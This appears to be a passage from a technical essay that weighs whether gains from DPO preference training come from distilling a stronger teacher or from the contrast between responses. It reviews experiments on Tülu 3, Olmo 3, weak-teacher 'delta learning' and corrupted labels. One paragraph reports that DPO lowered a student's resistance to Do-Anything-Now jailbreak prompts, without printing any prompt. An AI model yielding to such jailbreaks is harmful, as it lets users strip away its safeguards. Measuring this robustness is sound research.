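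Their other explanation uses a toy problem with 100 possible actions, each with a known reward. The teacher's actions centre on the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions. The other starts from the student's distribution, fits a reward model to 500,000 ranked pairs of the student's own actions, and shifts towards the actions with the highest estimated reward. The second policy improves on the student but still earns much less reward than the imitator, because the student rarely tries the best actions. Lowering $\beta$ would shift the policy further towards actions with high estimated reward, but would also make it exploit errors in those estimates. If the student's samples included actions above the 80th percentile, learning from rankings could outperform imitation.

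This is the same limit that kept excellent responses rare in the three-type example of the last section. It doesn't explain the language model experiments very well, though. Every pair in those experiments contained a teacher response. When GPT-4 was the teacher, DPO still added almost nothing, even though the data were full of responses that the student would never have generated on its own.

### When the rejected responses cancel out

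A better explanation comes from the DPO update itself. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* considers chosen responses from a fixed source and rejected responses sampled afresh from the current student. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ in front of the update stays close to ½ while $\beta$ is small. Averaged over the student's own responses, the rejected term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_r\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

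A student's probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing down every response in proportion to how often the student writes it has no net effect. This leaves the SFT update on the chosen responses, multiplied by $\beta/2$. The next term in the expansion is a mild penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so DPO in this setting is roughly SFT with that penalty added.

Sharma and colleagues also used the student's own responses, but generated them before DPO began. The cancellation would hold for the first steps and weaken as the student moved away from its starting point. That probably accounts for part of their result. It also helps explain why SPIN did so much better than SFT even though its rejected responses came from the student. The SPIN student had already gone through SFT on the same dialogues, so the SFT part of the update could add little.

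The paper tests the prediction on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. For each UltraFeedback prompt, a separate reward model scored responses from several sources, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen response. The first two training columns below compare SFT on these responses with DPO that uses fresh student responses as the rejected ones. The last column is from another experiment in the paper, which paired the same chosen responses with the worst ones available.

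| Benchmark | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO, student's responses rejected | DPO, worst responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 36.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.1 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 46.8 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.4 |

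SFT and DPO with student-written rejections give nearly identical results, as the derivation predicts. SFT also reproduces almost all of the AlpacaEval gain of the run in the last column and about two thirds of its TruthfulQA gain, but none of its gains on MMLU and IFEval. Someone who looked only at AlpacaEval would conclude that imitation explains everything. The gains beyond SFT shrink when the rejected responses are better. With the second-best response rejected, the student scored 62.5 on MMLU and 58.7 on TruthfulQA.

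*What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, and its evidence on AlpacaEval is strong. But a reward model had selected those responses from a larger pool, so the SFT student was also learning from the reward model's judgments. SFT closely matched DPO, which shows that the student didn't need the rejected responses, but it still needed the ranking that determined which responses it imitated.

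### Olmo 3, where imitation made the student worse

*Olmo 3* reports the opposite result from the same baseline. It compares continued SFT on the chosen responses with DPO on the full pairs. The table gives all ten scores from the paper.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | Student before | After SFT on chosen | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.8 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BigBench Hard | 90.6 | 41.5 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
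| GPQA | 64.7 | 27.2 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 78.2 | 29.8 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGI Eval | 90.2 | 59.2 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.0 | 15.2 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 80.3 | 11.2 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.9 | 14.8 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 89.6 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| IFEval | 87.4 | 62.3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average | 83.2 | 35.1 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

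SFT lowered every score, by 5.8 points on average and by 11.9 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. DPO raised seven of the ten scores but lowered those on MMLU, BigBench Hard and IFEval. On IFEval, DPO did slightly worse than SFT, even though Qwen3 32B scores 25 points higher than Qwen3 0.6B on that test. So training on the contrast between the two models' responses doesn't transfer every difference between the models.

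The developers conjecture that Qwen3 32B's responses are weaker than the data the student had already seen, and so no longer useful to imitate. The student had just trained for two passes on about 2.3 million examples from earlier teachers, and the developers had checked much of that data for correctness, for instance by running test cases on code. They filtered the Qwen3 32B responses by topic and for mentions of other models, which would not remove wrong answers.

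That explanation may be partly right, but it is incomplete. Qwen3 32B is better than the student on all ten benchmarks, by 13 points on average. A student that copied it perfectly would have gained those 13 points, but this one got worse, so the copying itself must have gone wrong. The SFT run shows that this student, with these settings, couldn't turn the teacher's text into better answers, which leaves open whether the text contained anything useful to learn.

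### Why a failed baseline is hard to read

A similar failure occurs even when the student clearly has something to learn from the teacher. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compares students trained by SFT on different teachers' answers to the same prompts. The students scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on CL-bench, which tests the use of new material supplied in the prompt. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 but produced the weakest student, while a mid-ranked teacher produced the best. Kimi-K3's student learned to reason as briefly as its teacher but did not perform as well. When asked to play a character while helping a user who had lost a screw, it reasoned for 155 tokens and addressed the lost screw but did not play the character. A weak model may need to reason for longer than the strong model it imitates.

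Sometimes the SFT baseline is unreliable. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compares DPO with SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses, using two AlpacaEval win rates, one of them adjusted for length. With Mistral-7B, DPO scored 9.37% and 16.77%, while SFT scored 0.27% and 1.74%. The paper suggests that UltraFeedback's chosen responses are poor material for SFT. But in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, SFT on the best responses to UltraFeedback prompts gave a gain of 23 points, though with a different response pool and a different starting model. An SFT model that loses at least 98% of its comparisons may simply have had a bad training run, and its score is a poor estimate of what imitation can do.

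The most informative comparison for this purpose uses one teacher model for both responses in each pair, so a student can't lower its loss just by distinguishing a stronger model's responses from a weaker model's. Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026), in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*, saved the responses that a Qwen3-4B model wrote during reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, each of which a program had marked correct or incorrect. They trained five students by SFT on correct responses, and the same five by DPO on pairs of a correct and an incorrect response to the same problem. The table shows the students' accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, when the training responses were selected at random.

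| Student | Before | SFT on correct responses | DPO on correct over incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.3 | 46.3 | 52.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 55.1 | 54.6 | 58.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8 | 18.6 | 7.2 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 37.9 | 47.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7 | 72.2 | 76.2 |

An experimenter who tested only SmolLM3 would find, as with Olmo, that SFT doesn't help and DPO does. Someone who tested only Gemma on the same data might conclude that imitation explains the whole gain. With a second teacher, trained on a different set of problems, DPO on random pairs beat SFT for only one of the five students. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be noise, but Gemma's 11-point gap is large.

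Tiwari and colleagues trace DPO's failures to students that initially assign very low probability to the chosen responses. When they selected the responses with the highest probability under the teacher, which also tend to be probable under other models, DPO matched or beat SFT for most students but still left Gemma near its starting point. Adding a short stage of SFT before DPO raised Gemma from 4.3% to 17.1%. For a student like Gemma, an experimenter can't divide the gain into separate amounts for imitation and contrast, because DPO only works once imitation has made the chosen responses likely enough.

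The comparison is tighter if both runs keep the SFT loss and only one adds the contrast. ORPO, an alternative to DPO, combines an SFT term on the chosen response with a term that compares the two responses. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, used ORPO to train Qwen3-8B as a search agent, after DPO had cut its share of correctly formatted responses from 97% to 83%. ORPO brought the share back to 97%. SFT alone on the chosen responses, which came from the weaker Qwen3-4B, left the student below its starting score, whereas training with the contrast improved it. The student apparently needed imitation to keep its format and the contrast to get better answers.

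### What the contrast can still carry from the teacher

If a well-tuned SFT baseline fails but DPO succeeds, the gain depends on the rejected responses. That dependence doesn't show that the gain comes from preference learning rather than distillation.

In the Olmo 3 run, SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses alone lowered the scores. Every DPO update contained the same SFT update but also subtracted the update for Qwen3 0.6B's response, and the scores rose. The two models come from the same family and probably share many habits of layout, phrasing and reasoning style. SFT would train the student to adopt all of them, and it would lose some of what it had learned from its earlier teachers. In the DPO update, the shared habits roughly cancel, leaving what the large model does and the small one doesn't. Much of that may be good reasoning, but it still comes from Qwen3 32B, so if this explanation is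 right, DPO worked as a more selective kind of distillation. Pairing the same chosen responses with bad ones from an unrelated family would test this, since less would then cancel.

There is some evidence that the student acquired new abilities. *Olmo 3* reports that DPO also raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, on the AIME problems for $k$ up to 32. If the student had only become more consistent at problems it could already solve, pass@1 would have improved much more than pass@32. The developers take the result as a sign that contrastive training extends what the model can reason through. Distillation would also be expected to produce it, as in the three-type example.

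The formula for the end point of training leads to the same conclusion, because it contains the chosen source's distribution $C$ whether or not SFT on samples from $C$ would help. A failed imitation baseline rules out only one way of using the teacher's text, which may still have been necessary. Testing whether it was necessary requires removing the strong teacher. Geng and colleagues did this and raised a Tülu 3 student's average from 57.2 to 63.4 using chosen responses from a 3B model.

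## Chosen responses from models no stronger than the student

A student would not improve by perfectly copying a teacher no better than itself, so any improvement has to come from something else in the preference pairs. This matched-capability control tests distillation more directly than SFT on the chosen responses does, because the result doesn't depend on how well SFT works.

The argument holds only if the teacher is no better than the student at what the evaluator measures. Two models with the same average can differ greatly on single benchmarks, and even with the same score on one benchmark they may fail on different problems. A student that learned its teacher's methods for the problems it used to miss could then outscore both the teacher and its earlier self by imitation. Geng and colleagues ran the control in several forms, which meet these conditions to different degrees. Their delta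 learning hypothesis is that learning from the quality gap between two weak responses can improve a stronger model, even when SFT on the better response would hurt it.

### Removing the strong teacher, then the judge

Their pilot experiment reuses UltraFeedback. They removed every response from a model rated above 1,100 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of anonymous models. This excluded GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and WizardLM-70B. The highest-rated remaining model, Vicuna-33B, is rated 1,091. The two students, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, are rated 1,103 and 1,176. By the standard rating formula, Vicuna-33B would win 48% of votes against the smaller student and 38% against the larger one.

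SFT on the chosen responses lowered the 3B student's average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, and the 8B student's from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the full pairs raised them to 59.0 and 64.5. The pilot removed the strong teacher but still relied on a strong judge, because GPT-4's scores determined which response in each pair was chosen. The best of several weak models' responses is better than what any one of those models usually writes.

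A second experiment removes the judge too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct each answered 50,000 prompts, and the 8B model was then trained to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's. The chosen responses therefore came from the student itself, not a stronger model. DPO raised the student's average across eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of them. SFT on the same chosen answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 63.2.

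This is the tightest control in the paper, but its gain is small enough to be noise. The 1.1-point difference between the two directions of preference is better evidence, because both runs trained on the same text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been through extensive post-training, so it may have had little left to gain.

### Three bold sections over two

Geng and colleagues also built a toy case in which quality means the number of bold section headings in a response. When a prompt asks for bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes 5.9 of them on average. The same model wrote the training responses. It was told to include an exact number of bold sections, and a program checked the count.

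| Training | Sections in chosen response | Sections in rejected response | Average sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

After training to prefer responses with three sections over responses with two, the student wrote far more sections than any response in its data. Training barely changed the student when the chosen and rejected responses had equal numbers of sections, so DPO on these prompts doesn't add sections by itself. The formula for DPO's end point can't predict the figure of 81 sections, because neither source ever writes more than three. The student must have generalized from preferring three sections over two to preferring more sections in general. In the example the paper prints, it turned almost every word into its own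 heading.

This clearly shows that a student can improve on a measure without seeing any response as good as its own, and that the pairs teach it which way to change but not how far. Imitation can overshoot too. SFT on nine-section responses led to 24.6 sections, so the claim that copying stops at the teacher's level is only approximately true.

### A 3B teacher for an 8B student

The main experiment applies the same idea to a full post-training recipe. The student is Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model from which the Allen Institute for AI made Tülu 3. Geng and colleagues kept the original prompts, apart from about 6,000 duplicates, and replaced all the responses. Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct every rejected one, and no judge compared the two. GPT-4o rated the new chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 4.44 for those in the original data.

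The student's average over eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The official Tülu 3 model, trained with DPO on the original data, scored 63.0 in the same evaluation. Both teams reported the best of several random seeds, so the 0.4-point difference means little, and the weak data did about as well as the original. SimPO, a related loss that needs no reference policy, reached 62.4, so the result doesn't depend on DPO in particular.

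Choosing the larger model's response in each pair is a crude rule, but it matched GPT-4o's labels on 80.5% of the pairs. The student scored 62.9 when trained on GPT-4o's labels instead.

The paper's test on another student is less useful for ruling out distillation. OLMo-2-7B-SFT rose from 50.0 to 55.0 on the same Qwen pairing, about the same as the 54.8 it reached with its own original preference data. But Qwen 2.5 3B averages 57.5 on these benchmarks, 7.5 points above this student's starting score, so the student could have improved by copying it. Pairs from two fixed models also don't always work. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found that such pairs lowered a 1B student's average by 0.14 points, while judged responses from many models raised it by 4.80.

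### Checking the match benchmark by benchmark

At 57.5 against 57.2, Qwen 2.5 3B and Tülu-3-8B-SFT are almost equal on average. On single benchmarks they are far apart.

| Benchmark | Qwen 1.5B (rejected) | Qwen 3B (chosen) | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.7 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 69.4 |
| PopQA | 15.4 | 15.7 | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| MATH | 41.6 | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 |
| GSM8K | 66.2 | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
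| AlpacaEval 2 | 7.2 | 17.8 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
| IFEval | 44.2 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 |
| BigBench Hard | 45.9 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| DROP | 14.1 | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.5 | 57.2 | 46.8 | 57.7 |
| HumanEval | 83.0 | 90.5 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 79.8 | 87.4 | 79.8 | 81.7 |

The teacher outscores the student on seven of the eleven benchmarks. On MATH it scores twice as high, so the student's 11.4-point gain there could come from ordinary imitation. So could the gains on TruthfulQA and MMLU, where the student rose almost exactly to the teacher's level.

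IFEval is the clearest evidence that the gains aren't just copying. The teacher scores 7.3 points below the student on this test, which a program marks, yet the student still gained 7.3 points. On AlpacaEval 2 the student finished at twice its teacher's win rate. Copying can't easily explain that either, but a language model judges this benchmark and may be rewarding something other than quality. Length can't be the main cause. It may have helped, because the chosen responses were shorter than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777 on average) and the benchmark corrects for length. But pairs from Qwen 1.5B and 0.5B differed much more in length (777 tokens against 1,318) and raised AlpacaEval 2 only to 15.8.

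If we credit imitation with every point the student gained up to the teacher's own score, imitation could account for about half of the student's total gain across all the benchmarks. Slightly more than half of the remaining gain comes from AlpacaEval 2.

Geng and colleagues trained the same student on two other pairings, which allow a stricter check. The next table groups the eleven benchmarks by whether the teacher beats the untrained student.

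| Chosen over rejected | Average before and after | Benchmarks where the teacher is no better | Mean gain on those | Mean gain on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.2 → 63.4 | 4 | 2.6 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 57.2 → 61.1 | 7 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 57.2 → 59.3 | 10 | 1.4 | 8.7 |

The last row comes closest to a matched-capability control at this scale. Qwen 1.5B is better than the student only on MATH, and on the other ten benchmarks the student still gained 1.4 points on average, with eight scores up and two down. So the effect is real, but much smaller than the headline figure of 6.2 points. In all three pairings, the gains were several times larger on benchmarks where the teacher outscored the student.

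Imitation probably doesn't explain all of that difference. MATH, AlpacaEval 2 and TruthfulQA are also among the benchmarks that rose most with the original Tülu 3 data, so the student may have had the most room to improve there. On MATH, the teacher's score hardly affected the student's. Teachers scoring 39.6, 41.6 and 63.1 produced students scoring 40.9, 39.9 and 42.6, and the original data also produced a student scoring 42.6. If the student were learning mathematics from the teacher, the best teacher's student should have had a larger lead.

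The student may instead have picked up a habit that all these teachers share. The researchers read through the pairs and found prompts where Qwen 3B wrote out its reasoning and Qwen 1.5B gave only the answer. Learning to write out reasoning would help on mathematics problems however accurate the teacher was, but it would still be a form of imitation. All three teachers beat the student's starting score on MATH, so none of these runs can settle the question for that benchmark.

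The control also removes strong teachers only from the preference stage. The student's SFT data still came from strong models, so the weak pairs could be bringing out abilities that the student learned from that data.

The results of one safety test in the paper fit neither explanation. Before DPO, the student resisted 87.7% of the prompts in Do-Anything-Now, a set of attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Llama 3B resists 95.0% and Llama 1B 87.0%, so both copying the larger model and learning from the contrast should have helped. After training on pairs of their responses, the student resisted only 73.0%. Resistance also fell with the two Qwen datasets and with the original Tülu 3 data. The researchers suspect that the prompts, which all four datasets share, caused the drop.

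### Why two poor teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues prove that this is possible in logistic regression, a simple model that answers yes-or-no questions by dividing the space of inputs with a flat boundary. A direction in that space defines each model, and another defines the true answers. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the true one. Accuracy is 80% at 36°, 70% at 54°, 60% at 72°, and 50%, the same as chance, at 90°.

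Two teachers label each input, and training moves the student towards the better teacher's label and away from the worse teacher's. When the teachers agree, the two updates cancel, so the student learns only from inputs on which they disagree. On average, the updates from those inputs move the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's.

Suppose the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate and their errors are unrelated. The better one is then right in about 61% of their disagreements. Labels that favor the better teacher can still help a student that is already right 80% of the time, because the better teacher is closer to the true direction and subtracting the worse one leaves a component in that direction. What remains of the teachers' errors moves the student at right angles to the true direction. In a space with many dimensions, this movement is almost always unrelated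 to the student's own errors, so it hardly changes the student's accuracy if it is small.

The theorem turns this into a condition. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the angles between the true direction and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. A short enough period of training improves the student whenever

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle$$

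where $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the three models that point away from the truth, and the angle brackets measure how far the teachers' leftover errors line up with the student's. The left side depends on the gap between the teachers and on the student's room to improve. How good the teachers are in absolute terms doesn't matter. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs at 70% and 60% would improve the 80% student.

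The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be tiny. In the example with unrelated errors, the student peaks at 80.2% and then gets worse, falling towards 57% if training continues indefinitely. If the two teachers instead make the same kind of error and the worse one just makes more of it, most of the sideways part of the update cancels and the student peaks at 87.4%. This may be another reason why pairs from a single model family work well.

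### How large the gap has to be

To see how the gap affects real training, Geng and colleagues paired the seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, in all 21 possible ways. Every pair used the same 100,000 prompts, with the larger model's response as the chosen one. They measured the quality gap between two models as the difference in their average GPT-4o ratings, based on 10,000 responses from each model. The student was always Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

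Its performance after DPO rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data, which came from a very different recipe, fell on the same curve. Both that data and the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B had gaps above the level where performance stopped rising, which would explain why the two datasets did equally well.

The gain from DPO levelled off once the teacher was about as good as the student. If DPO worked by distillation, the gain should have kept growing with stronger teachers, as it did for SFT on the same models' responses. SFT helped only when the teacher was better than the student, and it helped more with each larger teacher. DPO with a 3B teacher beat SFT on the 72B model's responses. Each point on the DPO curve is the best result over a teacher's possible partners. The 72B model had six partners and the 1.5B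 model had one, which should have favored large teachers, yet the curve stayed nearly flat. The SFT comparison is a little unfair, because the student had already been through SFT on responses from GPT-4o and other strong sources.

Three pairings departed from the pattern. With Qwen 1.5B as teacher, the student gained less than the gap predicted. This was the only teacher well below the student's level, so the quality of chosen responses matters when it is low. The other two pairings used chosen responses from the 72B model and rejected responses from the 32B or 14B model, and both made the student worse. These pairs contain the best chosen responses, so good chosen responses are not enough. A small gap would explain a lack of improvement, but not harm. During training on these pairs, the student's probability fell for both chosen and rejected responses. The researchers suspect that when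 both responses are much better than the student's own, lowering the probability of the rejected one suppresses good behavior. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Better chosen responses or a wider gap

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT but reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the chosen responses matters most and the gap between chosen and rejected responses much less. Its central experiment uses six datasets made from UltraFeedback's original responses. A reward model scored every response, which let the researchers vary the quality of the chosen responses and the gap separately. Before training, the student's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

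| Dataset | Mean score of chosen | Mean gap | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good chosen, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 76.9 | 81.2 |
| The same chosen responses, gap narrowed | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 64.7 | 76.5 | 81.3 |
| Good chosen, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 64.0 | 74.2 | 80.8 |
| The same chosen responses, gap widened | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 64.2 | 75.1 | 80.5 |
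| Poor chosen, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 61.9 | 73.8 | 80.5 |
| Poor chosen, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 62.6 | 72.3 | 78.0 |

With the gap held roughly constant, improving the chosen responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the gap was wide and 7.1 when it was narrow. Widening the gap added 4.6 points with good chosen responses and 3.0 with poor ones, but those figures overstate the gap's effect because the datasets with wider gaps also had somewhat better chosen responses. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. The six AlpacaEval 2 scores rank in the same order as the chosen responses' scores.

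A second set of runs supports the same conclusion. When the rejected response was the worst available, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was the best available, changing the rejected response from second best to worst raised the score only from 33.6 to 36.5, even though this was the larger change by the reward model's scores.

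Much of the apparent conflict with delta learning disappears because Geng and colleagues also found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain point. If a gap of 1.34 on the reward model's scale is already past that point, widening it to 4.51 should make little difference, which is what happened. This can't be checked directly because the two studies' scales aren't comparable. Both studies also found that poor chosen responses limit the gain. The UltraFeedback pool is mostly models from 2023, and many of its poorer responses are probably worse than what this student writes. The Qwen 1.5B teacher also fell short in that range.

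Papers still disagree on how much a student needs chosen responses better than its own. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the student can become, and calls it "intuitively unreasonable" to expect a student to become much better than those responses. The 3B teacher is a counterexample, since its student rose from 12.2 to 36.1 on AlpacaEval 2 although the teacher itself scores 17.8. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* got the same student to 36.5 with the best chosen responses in its pool. The two papers used different settings to generate answers, so the comparison is only rough, but excellent chosen responses were evidently not necessary for a score at this level.

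Differences in benchmarks also make the studies seem to disagree more than they do. In the six-dataset experiment, improving the chosen responses raised scores on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K by 0.7 to 3.1 points, far less than on AlpacaEval 2. Geng and colleagues reported averages over eleven benchmarks, so a large change on one benchmark has little effect on the average.

Nor are the gains from better chosen responses evidence of distillation, since a reward model again picked those responses.

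### Weak pairs for models that reason

In 2026, two groups extended the control to students that write out long chains of reasoning. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from several model families, all of which performed worse than the student. The best single pairing raised the student's average by 4.7 points on four reasoning benchmarks and by 3.0 on search tasks. The prompts for the reasoning pairs came from the training set of GSM8K, which was also one of the four benchmarks, so familiarity with that type of problem may account for part of the reasoning gain.

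They also combined several pairings. Training on the sets of pairs one after another left the student worse than before, but training a separate update for each pairing and merging the updates raised the gains to 6.8 and 7.3 points. The student seems to learn partly different things from different pairings, which would be surprising if the pairs only triggered some general effect of preference training.

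In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a much weaker teacher. Their student was Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, and their prompts were 16,500 mathematics problems. For one dataset, they chose solutions by s1-7B over solutions by s1-3B without checking any answers. The student solves 61.0% of the 2024 AIME problems, while s1-7B solves 18.5%. GSM8K is the only mathematics benchmark on which s1-7B outscores the student. For the other dataset, they used only solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model, and chose verified correct solutions over incorrect ones.

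SFT on s1-7B's solutions made the student worse, while SFT on DeepSeek-R1's made it better. DPO improved the student by similar amounts with either dataset. For s1-7B, this is strong evidence against distillation of mathematical ability, since the student had so little to gain from imitating it. The result doesn't show that a strong teacher is useless in DPO, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote both responses in every pair in its dataset, so they would share much of what makes it a strong model, and those strengths would cancel out. The gains may not come from learning which solutions are correct, because Lee and colleagues also saw improvement on mathematics from pairs in which the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right.

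They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and replaced the teacher with progressively stronger models. The student's results hardly changed on mathematics but improved steadily on science questions and programming, even though all the training problems were mathematical. A language model also rated the solutions from 1 to 5 on five aspects of reasoning, such as step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before). The gap in ratings between chosen and rejected solutions widened on all five aspects as the teacher improved, and Lee and colleagues attribute the gains outside mathematics to this wider gap.

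The models' own scores suggest another explanation.

| Model writing the chosen responses | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | TheoremQA (science and mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | Gap in step coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 80.0 | 20.6 | 51.4 | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| s1-14B | 88.4 | 29.8 | 58.6 | 7.9 | 1.60 |
| Nemotron-4B | 93.3 | 44.6 | 55.9 | 11.2 | 1.77 |
| Nemotron-8B (the student) | 91.2 | 50.8 | 55.6 | 12.1 | 2.01 |
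| s1-32B | 92.6 | 47.3 | 65.9 | – | 2.00 |
| Nemotron-49B | 94.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 27.7 | 2.08 |

Even the strongest teacher is barely better than the student at mathematics, but it is far ahead elsewhere. It scores more than twice as high as the student on LiveCodeBench, and 77.0 against 57.7 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The student therefore improved most where its strongest teachers were furthest ahead of it, as distillation predicts. But because the rejected model never changed, a better teacher always meant a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses, so the trend alone can't separate the effect of the teacher's quality from the effect of the gap.

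In the last three rows, the step-coherence gap is almost the same whether the chosen responses come from the student itself, s1-32B or Nemotron-49B. If the gap is what matters, training on the student's own solutions should help with science and programming about as much as training on Nemotron-49B's. An advantage for Nemotron-49B would suggest that its text carries something the student didn't have.

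## Wrong labels, random signals and absent teachers

Some gains need neither a better teacher nor a correct ranking. Training can raise a student's score by making it write longer answers, keep to a format or make more use of a method it already knew, and many different training signals can have these effects. Using a weak teacher doesn't rule out this explanation, because a student that improved after training on a 3B model's responses might have done so regardless of which response in each pair was labeled "chosen".

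An experimenter can test whether the training signal matters by keeping the prompts, responses and settings the same and corrupting the signal. Reversed pairs swap the chosen and rejected responses. Shuffled pairs label one response as chosen at random. Equal-quality pairs take both responses from one source, with no known difference in quality. In reinforcement learning, the experimenter can assign random rewards. When a teacher scores every token of a response, the experimenter can replace the scores with a constant.

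In the formula for DPO's end point, reversing the pairs swaps $C$ and $R$, which inverts the factor by which training multiplies the student's odds. In the two-type example, pairs from two weak models took the student from 50% good responses to 71%. The formula predicts that reversed pairs would take it down to 29% and shuffled pairs would leave it at 50%. Shuffling also removes imitation, because training then pushes the teacher's text down as often as up. A gain that survives shuffling therefore comes from neither distillation nor preference learning.

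Flipping only some of the labels is a weaker test. If a judge is right 80% of the time and an experimenter flips 30% of its labels, the resulting labels are still right 62% of the time. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) makes this distinction for a related kind of label, which marks the stronger of two preferences. It treats flip rates of 10% and 30% as tests of robustness to annotators' mistakes, and only a 50% rate as removing the signal.

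Labels clearly matter on ordinary chat data. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that, in DPO runs on UltraFeedback, the student's win rate against a model trained on clean labels fell from 50.0% to 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% as the share of flipped labels grew. The evidence on reasoning is much less clear.

### Right and wrong answers in every combination

Lee and colleagues tested whether a reasoning student learns from the correctness of the chosen answer. Nemotron-4B wrote every response, and the student was again Nemotron-8B. They built four datasets from the same 3,500 mathematics problems, one for each combination of right and wrong chosen and rejected answers, and ran DPO on each.

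All four runs, including the one trained on wrong answers chosen over right ones, scored higher on mathematics than the untrained student, which averaged about 71.1%. Training on right answers chosen over wrong ones gave the highest score, 73.0%, as one would expect, but the lowest, 71.9%, came from pairs in which both answers were wrong.

A spread of 1.1 points probably does not show that the labels matter. By a rough calculation from the sizes of the seven mathematics benchmarks, random variation in the sampled answers moves each average by about half a point. Four runs with identical true scores would then typically spread over about one point, even without variation between training runs. The evidence for gains over the untrained student is not much stronger, because all four comparisons share one baseline score. If that score were low by chance, all four runs would look like improvements.

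The science results fit the idea that labels matter a little better, but the differences are even smaller.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Science benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 57.26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 57.09 |
| Right | Right | 56.72 |
| Wrong | Right | 56.63 |

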